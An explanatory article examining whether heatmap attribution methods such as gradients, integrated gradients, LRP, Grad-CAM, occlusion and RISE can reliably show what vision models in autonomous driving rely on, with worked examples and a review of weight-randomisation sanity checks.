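# Can heatmap explanations verify what vision models rely on in autonomous driving and other safety-critical uses?

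## What a heatmap would have to show about a driving model

A heatmap explanation, also called a saliency map, gives each pixel or region of an image a score indicating how much it mattered to a vision model's output. Software usually draws the scores as colours over the image, with the warmest colours where the scores are highest. Researchers call the procedure that computes the scores from a model and an image an attribution method. Heatmaps are appealing because anyone can look at a coloured photograph, whereas nobody can read the millions of numerical weights in a modern vision model as they would read program code. But inferring that a model uses a pedestrian because the colour lands there depends on assumptions about the map, the model and the photographs, and any of these assumptions can be false.

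### Where vision models sit in a driving system

An image classifier gives one label, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", to a whole picture or a crop. To choose the label, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels the box. A segmentation model labels every pixel as road, pavement, person and so on. A steering network turns the camera image into a driving command, such as a steering angle, or into a path for the next few seconds.

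Classifiers, detectors and segmentation models usually belong to the perception stage of a modular system, which has separate components for perception, localisation, planning and control. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) points out that engineers can trace a mistake in such a system to the component where it began. An error in perception still carries forward into planning, however. A steering network is an end-to-end system, in which a single model maps sensor input to commands and need not produce a list of detected objects for an engineer to check. Pomerleau designed the first vision-based neural driving model in 1988, and modular cars won the American DARPA driving contests of 2005 and 2007, according to the review *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki,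 Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021). Many recent end-to-end models, called vision-language-action models, also write a sentence or more about the scene before they output a path.

Developers compute a heatmap for one number in a model's output, such as the logit for "pedestrian", the confidence of one box, or the steering angle, so how to read the map depends on the kind of model. It is fairly clear which part of the image should matter to a pedestrian classifier, but much less clear for a steering angle, since the kerb, the lane markings and a parked van may all be good reasons to turn the wheel.

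### Why a good test score is not enough

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Developers usually judge a model by its score on test images held out from training. Those images tend to come from the same collection as the training images, so a spurious cue found throughout the collection helps the model on both.

The best-known example is a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues built for *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They hand-picked the 20 training images so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier output "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the frame, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Ribeiro and colleagues made the classifier bad deliberately to see whether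 people would notice, so the case doesn't show how often such faults arise by accident. A test could miss this fault if its pictures were chosen in the same way as the training pictures, because the snow rule would make no mistakes on them.

The same paper also reports a text experiment in which the classifier with the higher test score did worse on new data. Two classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was trained on raw posts, including headers and author names, and the other on posts with many of those clues removed. On the standard test set, the first scored 94.0% and the second 88.6%. On separately collected web pages about the same two subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%.

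Driving adds a complication because a driving model's outputs change what its camera sees next. In imitation learning, developers train a model to copy the recorded actions of human drivers. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a model whose input image includes a dashboard light that turns on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on. It fits the recordings almost perfectly because the light and braking always occur together, but it fails on the road, where the light stays off until the model itself brakes. This is a thought experiment, though readers sometimes retell it as a real one. De Haan and colleagues did test the problem in Atari games by printing a symbol for the player's previous action onto each frame. In Pong, the model trained on those frames predicted held-out expert actions better but played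 worse. They also reproduce results by Wang and colleagues from a simulated driving task. A model that received the car's past positions had a better validation score than a model without that history (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it averaged more collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

Newer driving models still have the problem seen in these earlier cases. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, fed blank images to an end-to-end planner called VAD. Its perception module failed completely, but its planned paths hardly got worse because the planner relied on the car's own speed and motion. When He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, removed the camera image from one recent vision-language-action model,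 its average path error on recorded drives rose from 0.311 to 0.333 metres, or 7.1%. In a simulator, where the model's choices affected what happened next, its safety score fell by 14.6%. This suggests that the model made some use of the camera, although it already collided in 76.6% of the simulator's scenarios with the image intact. A developer who looked only at the path error would have learned very little about whether the model needed the camera.

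### Reliance, and a zebra crossing

A model uses, or relies on, a feature of an image if changing only that feature changes the model's output. If *f* is the model, *x* the image and *x′* the same image with that feature changed, the size of the difference between *f(x)* and *f(x′)* measures how much the model relies on the feature. Deliberately changing a feature in this way is called an intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) gives examples in which editing a pedestrian, a stop sign or a red light into the camera image shortened a planner's path or added braking.

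Keeping the rest of the scene unchanged when editing one object is the hard part. *SparseWAM* (2026), a paper on driving models, used an image generator to remove the car in front or insert a pedestrian, and two annotators checked every edited picture. They required that the edit was complete, that the road, the other traffic and the viewpoint were unchanged, and that there were no visible artefacts. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) excluded cases in which a vehicle was gone but the red glare of its tail-lights remained. A model that still brakes for such a picture may be responding to the glare.

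Suppose a classifier decides whether a crop from a street scene contains a pedestrian, and in its training data nearly all the people are on zebra crossings and nearly all the empty roads have no crossing. This example is hypothetical but plausible, since *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) treats the entanglement of objects with their backgrounds as a well-known property of detectors. The crossing is a spurious cue for whether a person is present, but a sensible one for predicting whether a pedestrian is about to cross. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018), a survey, cites a system whose predictions improved by up to 23% when it took account of context such as crossing lines and traffic signals.

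Three classifiers could come out of that training data, and the table gives the output of each for every combination of person and stripes.

| Picture | Classifier that uses the person | Classifier that uses the stripes | Classifier that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on a crossing | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| Empty road, no crossing | none | none | none |
| Person, no crossing | pedestrian | none | none |
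| Empty crossing | none | pedestrian | none |

All three classifiers get a perfect score on a test set made up of the first two rows. Only the last two rows separate them, and an intervention produces those pictures by erasing either the stripes or the person and keeping the other. The columns correspond roughly to what *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) calls no reliance, full reliance and conditional reliance on spurious features.

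As the right-hand column shows, erasing the person from a picture of an occupied crossing changes this classifier's output, so it does rely on the person by the definition above. But it would still miss somebody stepping out between parked cars, so a model can rely on a pedestrian and still be unsafe. A safety engineer wants to know whether a person is enough to trigger the output, even without stripes.

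Faithfulness is the degree to which a heatmap reflects what the model relies on, rather than what looks plausible to a person. For the classifier that uses the stripes, a faithful map would highlight the stripes, even though a map highlighting the person would look more plausible. Zablocki and colleagues warn that explanations produced after training may be shaped by how well they persuade users rather than how accurately they describe the system. This risk is greatest when a heatmap looks right, because people have little reason to investigate a map that highlights what they expected.

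### Four steps from the map to the conclusion

The inference "the map covers the pedestrian, so the model uses the pedestrian" needs all of the following to hold.

1. The map depends on the trained model.
2. The map depends on the class asked about.
3. The region the map highlights is what the model relies on.
4. The images inspected, and the people reading the maps, represent the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the driving system is meant to work.

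A program that traces outlines in photographs would mark the pedestrian in most street scenes, whether the classifier being explained was good, bad or a network of random numbers. If an attribution method behaves like this program, its maps carry information only about the photograph, not about the model. The method then fails at step 1, and the later steps in the chain cannot correct that failure.

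A method's heatmaps might depend on the model and still be the same for every class. Suppose the maps for "pedestrian" and "traffic light" both cover the person. The network may well process that part of the image intensively, but the maps are no evidence that the person raised the score for "pedestrian" in particular. For a steering network, which has no classes, the equivalent question is whether the map for "steer left" differs from the map for "steer right".

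Step 3 concerns reliance. A map can change with the model and the class but still highlight the wrong thing, for example the person when the classifier is counting stripes. Kim and colleagues built models whose reasoning they knew in advance, and found that even methods that had passed earlier tests of dependence on the model sometimes failed.

Even a faithful heatmap describes only one image, so a developer who inspects fifty maps from sunny afternoons learns only about the model's behavior in those conditions. Public driving data has similar gaps. Li and colleagues calculate that 73.9% of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, consists of driving straight ahead, so a casual sample of its frames would include few difficult turns. A heatmap's usefulness also depends on who reads it. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) cites user studies in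 which heatmaps helped people judge a model's decisions no better than the most similar training images did. If the researchers who validate a method read its maps more expertly than the assessors who will use it, success in the laboratory is weak evidence that the method will work for the assessors.

A method can pass one step and fail any of the others. A picture made by scrambling the network's weights into coloured noise would depend entirely on the model but be useless. Conversely, on a photograph where the classifier does use the person, the outline-tracing program produces a map that covers the right region, but only by coincidence. The map would have looked the same if the classifier had been using the stripes.

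### Finding a fault and certifying that there is none

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the heatmap is for. Zablocki and colleagues distinguish the designers of driving systems, who want to understand a model's shortcomings so that they can improve it, from insurers and certification organisations, who need guarantees. An unreliable map can still be useful to a designer. If one map in a hundred highlights the stripes, the designer can erase them and rerun the model to test whether it relies on them, and loses only an afternoon if it doesn't.

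The husky experiment is an example of this fault-finding use. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. After they saw the same pictures with explanations marking the influential regions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background. The change was large, but the sample was small, the fault was exaggerated, and there was no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. The more serious gap for certification is that the students never saw a sound wolf classifier. The experiment does not show whether they would have trusted one after seeing its explanations, or whether reassuring explanations could have led them to trust a bad one.

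A certifier has to rely on the absence of alarming heatmaps, which is informative only to the extent that a fault would have produced one. Suppose, for illustration, that one classifier in ten relies on the stripes, that inspecting the heatmaps exposes such a classifier 60% of the time, and that sound classifiers always give clean maps. A clean inspection then lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 4% (0.04 divided by 0.94). If the maps come from something like the outline-tracing program, they are clean whether or not there is a fault, and the chance stays at 10% however many the certifier inspects. The certifier therefore needs to know how often a method misses faults, and good-looking maps alone do not show that.

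An inspection can miss rare faults even if the heatmap method is perfectly faithful. Suppose an assessor draws 300 images at random from the operational design domain, and the maps expose every image on which the model relies on the stripes. A model that relies on them in 1% of images would still pass about 5% of inspections, and a model that relies on them in one image in 10,000 would pass 97%.

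## How heatmaps are computed

The scores in a heatmap measure different things under different attribution methods, so what a heatmap can miss also depends on the method. Most of the common methods date from 2013 to 2018, when the standard vision model was the convolutional network, which passes an image through layers of small filters. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and usually applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

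A single unit with two inputs is enough to show how most of the methods work:

s = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the brightness values of two pixels, and s is the logit for "pedestrian". If both pixels are 1, then s = 2. If both are 0, the sum inside the brackets is −1, so s = 0.

### Gradients

The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned it into a heatmap:

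scoreᵢ = |∂s/∂xᵢ|

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" scores each pixel value by the size of the gradient of a class's logit, the network's raw output for that class, with respect to that value. A colour pixel has three values, and the heatmap shows the largest of their three scores. The method uses the gradient because, for images close to the given one, any network behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the gradient supplies the weights. It uses the logit because the probability of a class can also rise when the logits of other classes fall.

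At x = (1, 1) the gradient of the example is (2, 1), but this holds only while the sum inside the ReLU is positive. At (0.4, 0.1) the sum is −0.1 and the gradient is (0, 0). At (0.5, 0.1) the sum is 0.1 and the gradient is (2, 1) again. Two nearly identical pictures can therefore get a blank map and a full one. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reports similar jumps in a real classifier. Changing an image too slightly for a person to notice sharply changed the gradient at a single pixel, although the predicted class stayed the same.

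Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of *n* noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ map(x + random noise)

With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the two nearby pictures get scores of about (0.82, 0.41) and (1.18, 0.59), which are much closer together. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10–20% of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They chose these settings by looking at the maps, since they had no record of what the classifier used. They also acknowledge that the scattered dots in an unsmoothed map could accurately reflect the network, in which case smoothing makes the map more plausible but less faithful. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that the noise pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, which puts new noise into the map.

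Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation itself. Software computes a gradient by working backwards from the output to the pixels, and at each ReLU it blocks the signal if the unit was inactive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also block the signal wherever it is negative:

signal passed back = signal received, if both the unit's input and the signal received are positive; otherwise 0

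Guided backpropagation gives (2, 1) again for the single-unit example, because nothing in it is negative. Its result differs from the gradient for t = s − ReLU(x₂). At (1, 1), a small rise in x₂ increases s and ReLU(x₂) equally, so the changes cancel and the gradient of t is (2, 0). Guided backpropagation deletes the negative signal and returns (2, 1), which wrongly attributes influence to x₂. Springenberg and colleagues wanted sharp pictures of the patterns that activate a unit, and the method produced them. They call the result an "imputed version" of the gradient. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later found that these maps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights.

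### Dividing the output among the pixels

A gradient describes a tiny change to the picture, but a developer may want to know how much each pixel contributed to the score. In a plain weighted sum, the contribution of a pixel is its weight times its value. Gradient times input applies the same idea to a network:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂s/∂xᵢ

In the example this gives (2, 1). The scores add up to 3 although the output is 2, because the method leaves out the bias of −1.

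A more serious problem is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would show nothing even though x is the only reason for the output. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of any content, usually a black image. It blends the baseline gradually into the real image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the difference between the two images:

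IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the two-pixel example with a zero baseline, the sum inside the ReLU at stage α is 3α − 1. The gradient is therefore zero for the first third of the path and (2, 1) for the rest, so the scores are (4/3, 2/3). These add up to 2, the difference between the outputs at the image and at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 blended images.

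The researchers who proposed integrated gradients argued for it from axioms because they couldn't devise an experiment to tell whether a bad map came from the attribution method, the model or an unnatural test image. One axiom requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same maps. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original claim that only integrated gradients satisfies the axioms, though different sets of axioms do identify it uniquely within a class of methods. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in a technical review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, that a method can satisfy such axioms and still produce useless explanations.

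Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides up the output one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output as the total "relevance". Each unit *k* then passes its relevance Rₖ back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

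Here aᵢ is the activity of unit *i* and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to *k*. In the example, the pixels contribute 2 and 1, so they split the output of 2 into 4/3 and 2/3, as with integrated gradients. But Bach and colleagues define LRP by the requirement that the total stays the same from layer to layer, and several rules meet it. One, which they describe for linear functions, shares the bias equally among the inputs. In the example, it gives 1.5 and 0.5, which also add up to 2.

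Practical versions of LRP add a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by something close to zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* sets ε to 1 in the final layer of its networks. In the example, that choice would give (1, 0.5) and leave a quarter of the output unassigned. An assessor who reads "computed with LRP" under a heatmap therefore doesn't know which calculation produced it.

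### When black means zero

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero. Gradient times input does the same when software encodes black as 0. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a map made this way can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognises it correctly. A pedestrian's black coat would be blank in the map for the same reason. A white baseline would avoid this but would blank out a white van.

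Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that changing the numbers used to encode a picture can change its heatmap even when the model's behaviour stays the same. They added a constant *m* to every input and adjusted the biases in the first layer to cancel it, so a unit with weights *w* and bias *b* got the new bias *b* − *w*ᵀ*m*. The adjusted network has the same weights as the original and gives the same output for every picture.

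In the two-pixel example, the second feature is absent when x = (1, 0). Adding 1 to both features gives (2, 1), and changing the bias from −1 to −4 keeps the output at 1.

| | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) |
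| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted too | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

After the input data is shifted, gradient times input assigns importance to a feature that was absent from the original picture. Integrated gradients does the same unless the developer shifts the baseline along with the data.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the experiment on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. Both networks classified 98.3% of digits correctly. Their gradient and guided backpropagation maps were identical, but their maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline differed. SmoothGrad maps matched whenever the underlying method's maps did, and differed otherwise. Integrated gradients gave matching maps when the baseline was an image filled with the darkest pixel value in the data. But when the shift was a checkerboard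 pattern, the maps differed for every baseline the researchers tried. They also built a shift from a hand-drawn cat to make gradient times input produce a map of their choosing.

Developers don't normally add an image of a cat to their training data, so the last result is mainly a warning about deliberate manipulation. But constant shifts are routine. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, trained their network on zero-centred images, so a value of zero meant an average pixel rather than a black one. Anyone interpreting a map from these methods has to know the encoding and the baseline.

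### Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with a late layer of the network and not with the pixels. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each feature map Aₖ a single weight, which is the average gradient of the class logit over all its positions. They then add up the weighted maps and discard negative totals:

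weightₖ = average over positions of ∂s/∂Aₖ

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ weightₖ × Aₖ)

If x₁ and x₂ are two positions in one feature map, their gradients of 2 and 1 average to 1.5. Grad-CAM uses this average as the weight for the whole map, so both positions score 1.5, although the output depends twice as strongly on x₁. But Grad-CAM needs only one run of the network and part of a backward pass, and Selvaraju and colleagues found its maps much more specific to the class than those of guided backpropagation.

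The resulting heatmap is coarse because the last convolutional layer in the networks used has only 14 × 14 positions, so each position covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. A distant pedestrian can be smaller than one of these squares. Each position also draws on an area of the image larger than its square, so a bright square over a person's legs may be a response to the stripes of the crossing around them.

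The final ReLU removes negative contributions, which count against the class. That is reasonable for "pedestrian", but when the output is a steering angle, a negative contribution shifts the angle in the other direction. To see these contributions, a developer has to reverse the sign of the gradient and compute a second map.

Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the coarse Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. In the example, the scores become (3, 1.5). Selvaraju and colleagues show a map for "tiger cat" that highlights the animal's stripes, which Grad-CAM alone cannot resolve. But all the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, and Adebayo and colleagues found that guided Grad-CAM, like guided backpropagation, is insensitive to the model's weights.

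### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed:

scoreᵢ = s(x) − s(x with part i covered)

Setting x₁ to zero in the example lowers the output from 2 to 0, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it from 2 to 1, so the scores are (2, 1). Covering a region is an intervention, so occlusion comes closer than the other methods to measuring reliance. The intervention is crude, because covering a pedestrian with a grey square does not produce an image of the road without the pedestrian. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the output may drop simply because the training data contained nothing like the altered image.

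RISE, a method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in *RISE* (2018), covers many places at once. It multiplies the image by thousands of random masks M and records the output each time. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows, the score of a pixel is in essence the average output over the masks that keep it:

scoreᵢ = E[s(x ⊙ M) × Mᵢ] / E[Mᵢ]

Here E is the average over masks and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If each pixel in the example has a 50% chance of being kept, the scores are (1.5, 1). A third pixel that the model ignores would score 0.75, the average output over all masks, so a positive RISE score doesn't by itself mean that a pixel matters. In practice, RISE makes each mask by enlarging a coarse random grid. These masks make the heatmaps smooth, so the smoothness carries no information about the network, though *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations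 for object detectors, counts it as an advantage of RISE.

These methods also treat combinations of features differently, which matters for the zebra-crossing classifiers. Let *p* be 1 if there is a person and *q* be 1 if there are stripes. One classifier computes ReLU(p + q − 1), which is positive only when both are present, and a second computes min(1, p + q), which is 1 when either is present. The table gives the scores for person and stripes, in that order, for a picture that contains both.

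| | Needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Output for person and stripes | 1 | 1 |
| Output for person alone | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient, for a small decrease in either feature | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Covering one at a time | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Random masks, minus the score of an ignored pixel | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Integrated gradients and random masks produce the same map for both classifiers, although only the second would detect a person who steps out between parked cars. Occlusion and the gradient produce different maps for the two classifiers, but these could mislead an assessor because the map highlights people for the classifier that misses this person and is blank for the one that detects them.

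### Detectors and segmentation models

RISE averages over a single score for each masked image, but a detector returns a list of boxes that can change with each mask. D-RISE, the version for detectors, starts from one chosen box. After each masking, it finds the returned box most similar to the chosen one and uses their similarity in place of s. This similarity is the product of the overlap between the two boxes, the similarity of their class scores and, where the detector reports it, its confidence that the returned box contains an object. A region can therefore score highly because hiding it moves the box, even if the label stays "pedestrian". To study the label alone, a developer has to leave out the overlap.

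Seg-Grad-CAM adapts Grad-CAM to segmentation models, which output a logit for every class at every pixel. The developer picks a set of pixels, adds up their logits for one class, and uses the total as s in the Grad-CAM formula. If the set is all the pixels that the model labels "person", the map shows what supports that label across the person's whole body. A map for a single pixel at the ankle may look quite different, with more weight on the pavement.

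### Attention maps in transformers

Most recent vision models are transformers, including those inside vision-language-action driving models. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In many classifiers an extra class token gathers information from the patches, and the last layer computes the logits from it. At each layer, attention decides how much of each patch token goes into the class token:

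attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

update to the class token = Σ attentionᵢ × valueᵢ

An attention layer computes its weights as softmax(QKᵀ/√*d*), where Q and K are matrices that the layer computes from the tokens and *d* is the length of their rows. Softmax turns each row of QKᵀ/√*d* into positive weights that add up to 1. An attention map displays these weights as colours. Producing the map takes almost no extra computation because the model computes the weights anyway.

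However, a large attention weight does not necessarily mean a large effect on the output. Suppose patch A has weight 0.8 and patch B has weight 0.2, and their values before weighting would add 0 and 5 to the "pedestrian" logit. Patch A then contributes nothing and patch B contributes 1, yet the attention map highlights A. The weights are also not specific to any class, so the map is the same for every class. After a few layers, each token contains information from many other patches, so its position no longer shows where that information came from.

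Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, consider attention maps insufficient as explanations and describe the literature on explaining vision transformers as sparse. They name two approaches for models that developers have already trained. Attention rollout follows the weights through all the layers. In its usual form it averages each layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, to allow for the information that a token keeps, and multiplies the results together:

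rollout = Ãₗ × … × Ã₂ × Ã₁, where Ã = (A + I)/2

Rollout accounts for the mixing of patches, but its heatmap is not specific to a class. Extensions of LRP to attention layers start from the logit of one class and pass its relevance back to the patches. Gradients, integrated gradients and random masks also work on a transformer without modification because they need only the model's derivatives or outputs.

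Jeanneret and colleagues prefer to change the model itself. Their Hindered Transformer stops patches from exchanging information, so the logit of each class is an exact sum of contributions from single patches. The heatmap is then part of the calculation that produces the answer. They tested it on six photo datasets, including birds, dogs, cars and aircraft but no street scenes, and accepted some loss of accuracy. The method requires training a new model, so a company could not use it to explain a driving model already on the road.

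### From scores to colours

Software then turns the scores into a picture, and its settings can change what a viewer sees even when the model stays the same. Many maps show absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs, since the gradient's sign flips between a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one. With integrated gradients or LRP, however, the sign separates evidence for the class from evidence against it, so an absolute-value map can give the same colour to a region that raises the "pedestrian" score and one that lowers it. Two-colour maps preserve this difference, often with red for positive scores and blue for negative ones.

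Most software then rescales each map to a fixed range. Scores of (2, 1) and (0.002, 0.001) look identical after this step, so a model that barely responds to a pedestrian can have as bright a map as one that responds strongly. Adebayo and colleagues, who rescaled their maps to run from −1 to 1, acknowledge that viewers can then no longer tell that integrated gradients scores add up to the model's output. A few extreme pixels can also leave the rest of a map almost black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the scores at the 99th percentile. In a 224 × 224 image, the top 500 or so pixels then get the same colour, even if one scores a hundred times higher than the others.

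Interpolation enlarges a Grad-CAM map from 196 numbers to about 50,000 coloured pixels. The soft outline that seems to follow a person's body comes from this interpolation, because the network produced only one number for each square. Some displays also hide everything below a threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% of the maximum when they drew boxes around objects. If the person scores 1 and the stripes score 0.14, that threshold would hide the stripes, but a threshold of 10% would leave them visible.

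## Heatmaps that stay the same when the model's weights are randomised

A trained network's weights hold everything it has learned from its training images. Replacing them all with random numbers leaves the network unable to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, so a heatmap that reflects the trained network should change too. Adebayo and colleagues based their 2018 weight randomisation test on this idea. The test checks whether the heatmap depends on the trained model, which is the first step in inferring from a highlighted pedestrian that the model uses the pedestrian. Most of the evidence dates from 2018 to 2023, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret parts of it.

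### Running the test

The test compares two heatmaps made with the same photograph, attribution method and class. The first map comes from the trained network. For the second, the tester replaces some or all of the network's weights with random numbers and computes the map again. If the two maps are alike, the replaced weights had little influence on them.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts with the top layer, which computes the logits, and works down layer by layer until every weight is random. Single-layer randomisation replaces the weights of one layer and keeps the trained weights in all the others, so it shows which layers a map depends on.

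For photographs, they mainly used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, and randomised its weights in 17 steps. They also tested two small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and thumbnail pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). One was convolutional and the other was fully connected, so each unit received input from every unit in the layer below. They drew the new weights from a normal distribution with the extreme values cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

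They compared the maps with four measures. Two were rank correlations, which sort the pixels of each map by score and compare the two orderings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. One rank correlation kept the signs of the scores and the other ignored them. The third measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness and pattern of matching patches. The fourth compares the directions of edges. To see what a low value looks like, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with pictures of random noise. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

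### Which maps changed

Gradient maps changed substantially once the weights were random, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM maps did too. But the Grad-CAM result depends on how similarity is measured. On Inception v3, the structural similarity (SSIM) between Grad-CAM maps from the original and randomised models stayed near the top of the range, close to the values for the two methods that failed.

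Those two methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that hardly changed in any of the networks, whichever layer the researchers randomised. In a medical example, the network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the hand bones. Guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and a completely random one. A radiologist could have mistaken the random network's map for an explanation of how the trained network judges bone age.

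A programming error exaggerated this result. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept the maps of both methods identical when randomisation reached the early layers. In their own runs, guided backpropagation maps still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer. The secure finding is therefore that guided backpropagation maps do not depend on the top of the network, though they do depend on some of the other weights.

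Integrated gradients and gradient times input still produced maps showing the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights. The rank correlation between these maps and the originals stayed high when the signs of the map values were ignored, but with signs included it dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

To see how this can happen, suppose four pixels have brightness values of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and the gradient at each is either 1 or −1.

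| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input, trained weights | 1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input, random weights | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Without their signs, the two maps are identical and their rank correlation is 1. With the signs, the correlation is only 0.2, and random signs would bring it close to zero over the thousands of pixels in a photograph. Three of the four pixels have switched between evidence for the class and evidence against it, but a display of absolute values would not show this.

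Integrated gradients therefore passes or fails depending on how the tester treats the signs of the attribution values. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the researchers who proposed the method, replied in 2018 that it passes when the tester keeps the signs. They are right about the values, but an assessor looking at a one-colour map can't tell which are positive and which are negative.

### Comparison with an edge detector

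An edge detector marks places in an image where brightness changes sharply, without using any classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with heatmaps for the same photographs and found a striking resemblance, closest for guided backpropagation and its variants. When they blacked out everything in a photograph except the edges and computed the heatmaps again, the guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same.

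An assessor who expects the model to rely on the pedestrian will probably accept a heatmap that traces the pedestrian's outline as an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues describe this risk as confirmation bias.

Even an ordinary gradient can trace edges when the network is simple enough. They analysed a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter across a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is then

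∂s/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where *w* holds the nine filter weights, *k* and *l* run from −1 to 1, and *a* is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it isn't. In a uniform area such as a clear sky, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. The outline appears in the map although nobody has trained the filter. The researchers suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but they didn't prove it.

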